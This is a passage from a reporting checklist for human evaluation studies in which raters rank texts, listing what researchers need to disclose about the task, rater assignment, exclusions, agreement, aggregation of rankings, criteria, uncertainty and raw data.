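- **Task:** the full instructions and examples, the wording and order of the criteria, and screenshots of the page.
- **Layout:** how the study set the starting order, whether raters could tie texts, and what they could learn about who wrote them.
- **Assignment:** which rater judged which set, with an anonymous code that stays the same throughout. Without it, nobody can resample raters, and Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often leave it out.
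- **Exclusions:** the rules for removing raters or rankings, when the researchers set them, and how many judgments they removed.
- **Agreement:** the measure used and its value for each criterion, before and after exclusions.
- **Combination:** the method for combining raters, the treatment of ties, and the software and any penalty used.
- **Criteria:** separate results for each one, any weights or minimums, and when the researchers chose them.
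- **Uncertainty:** the planned number of judgments, what the researchers resampled and how often, the number of tests, and the correction for it.
- **Data:** every original ranking, with its starting order, time taken and written justification.
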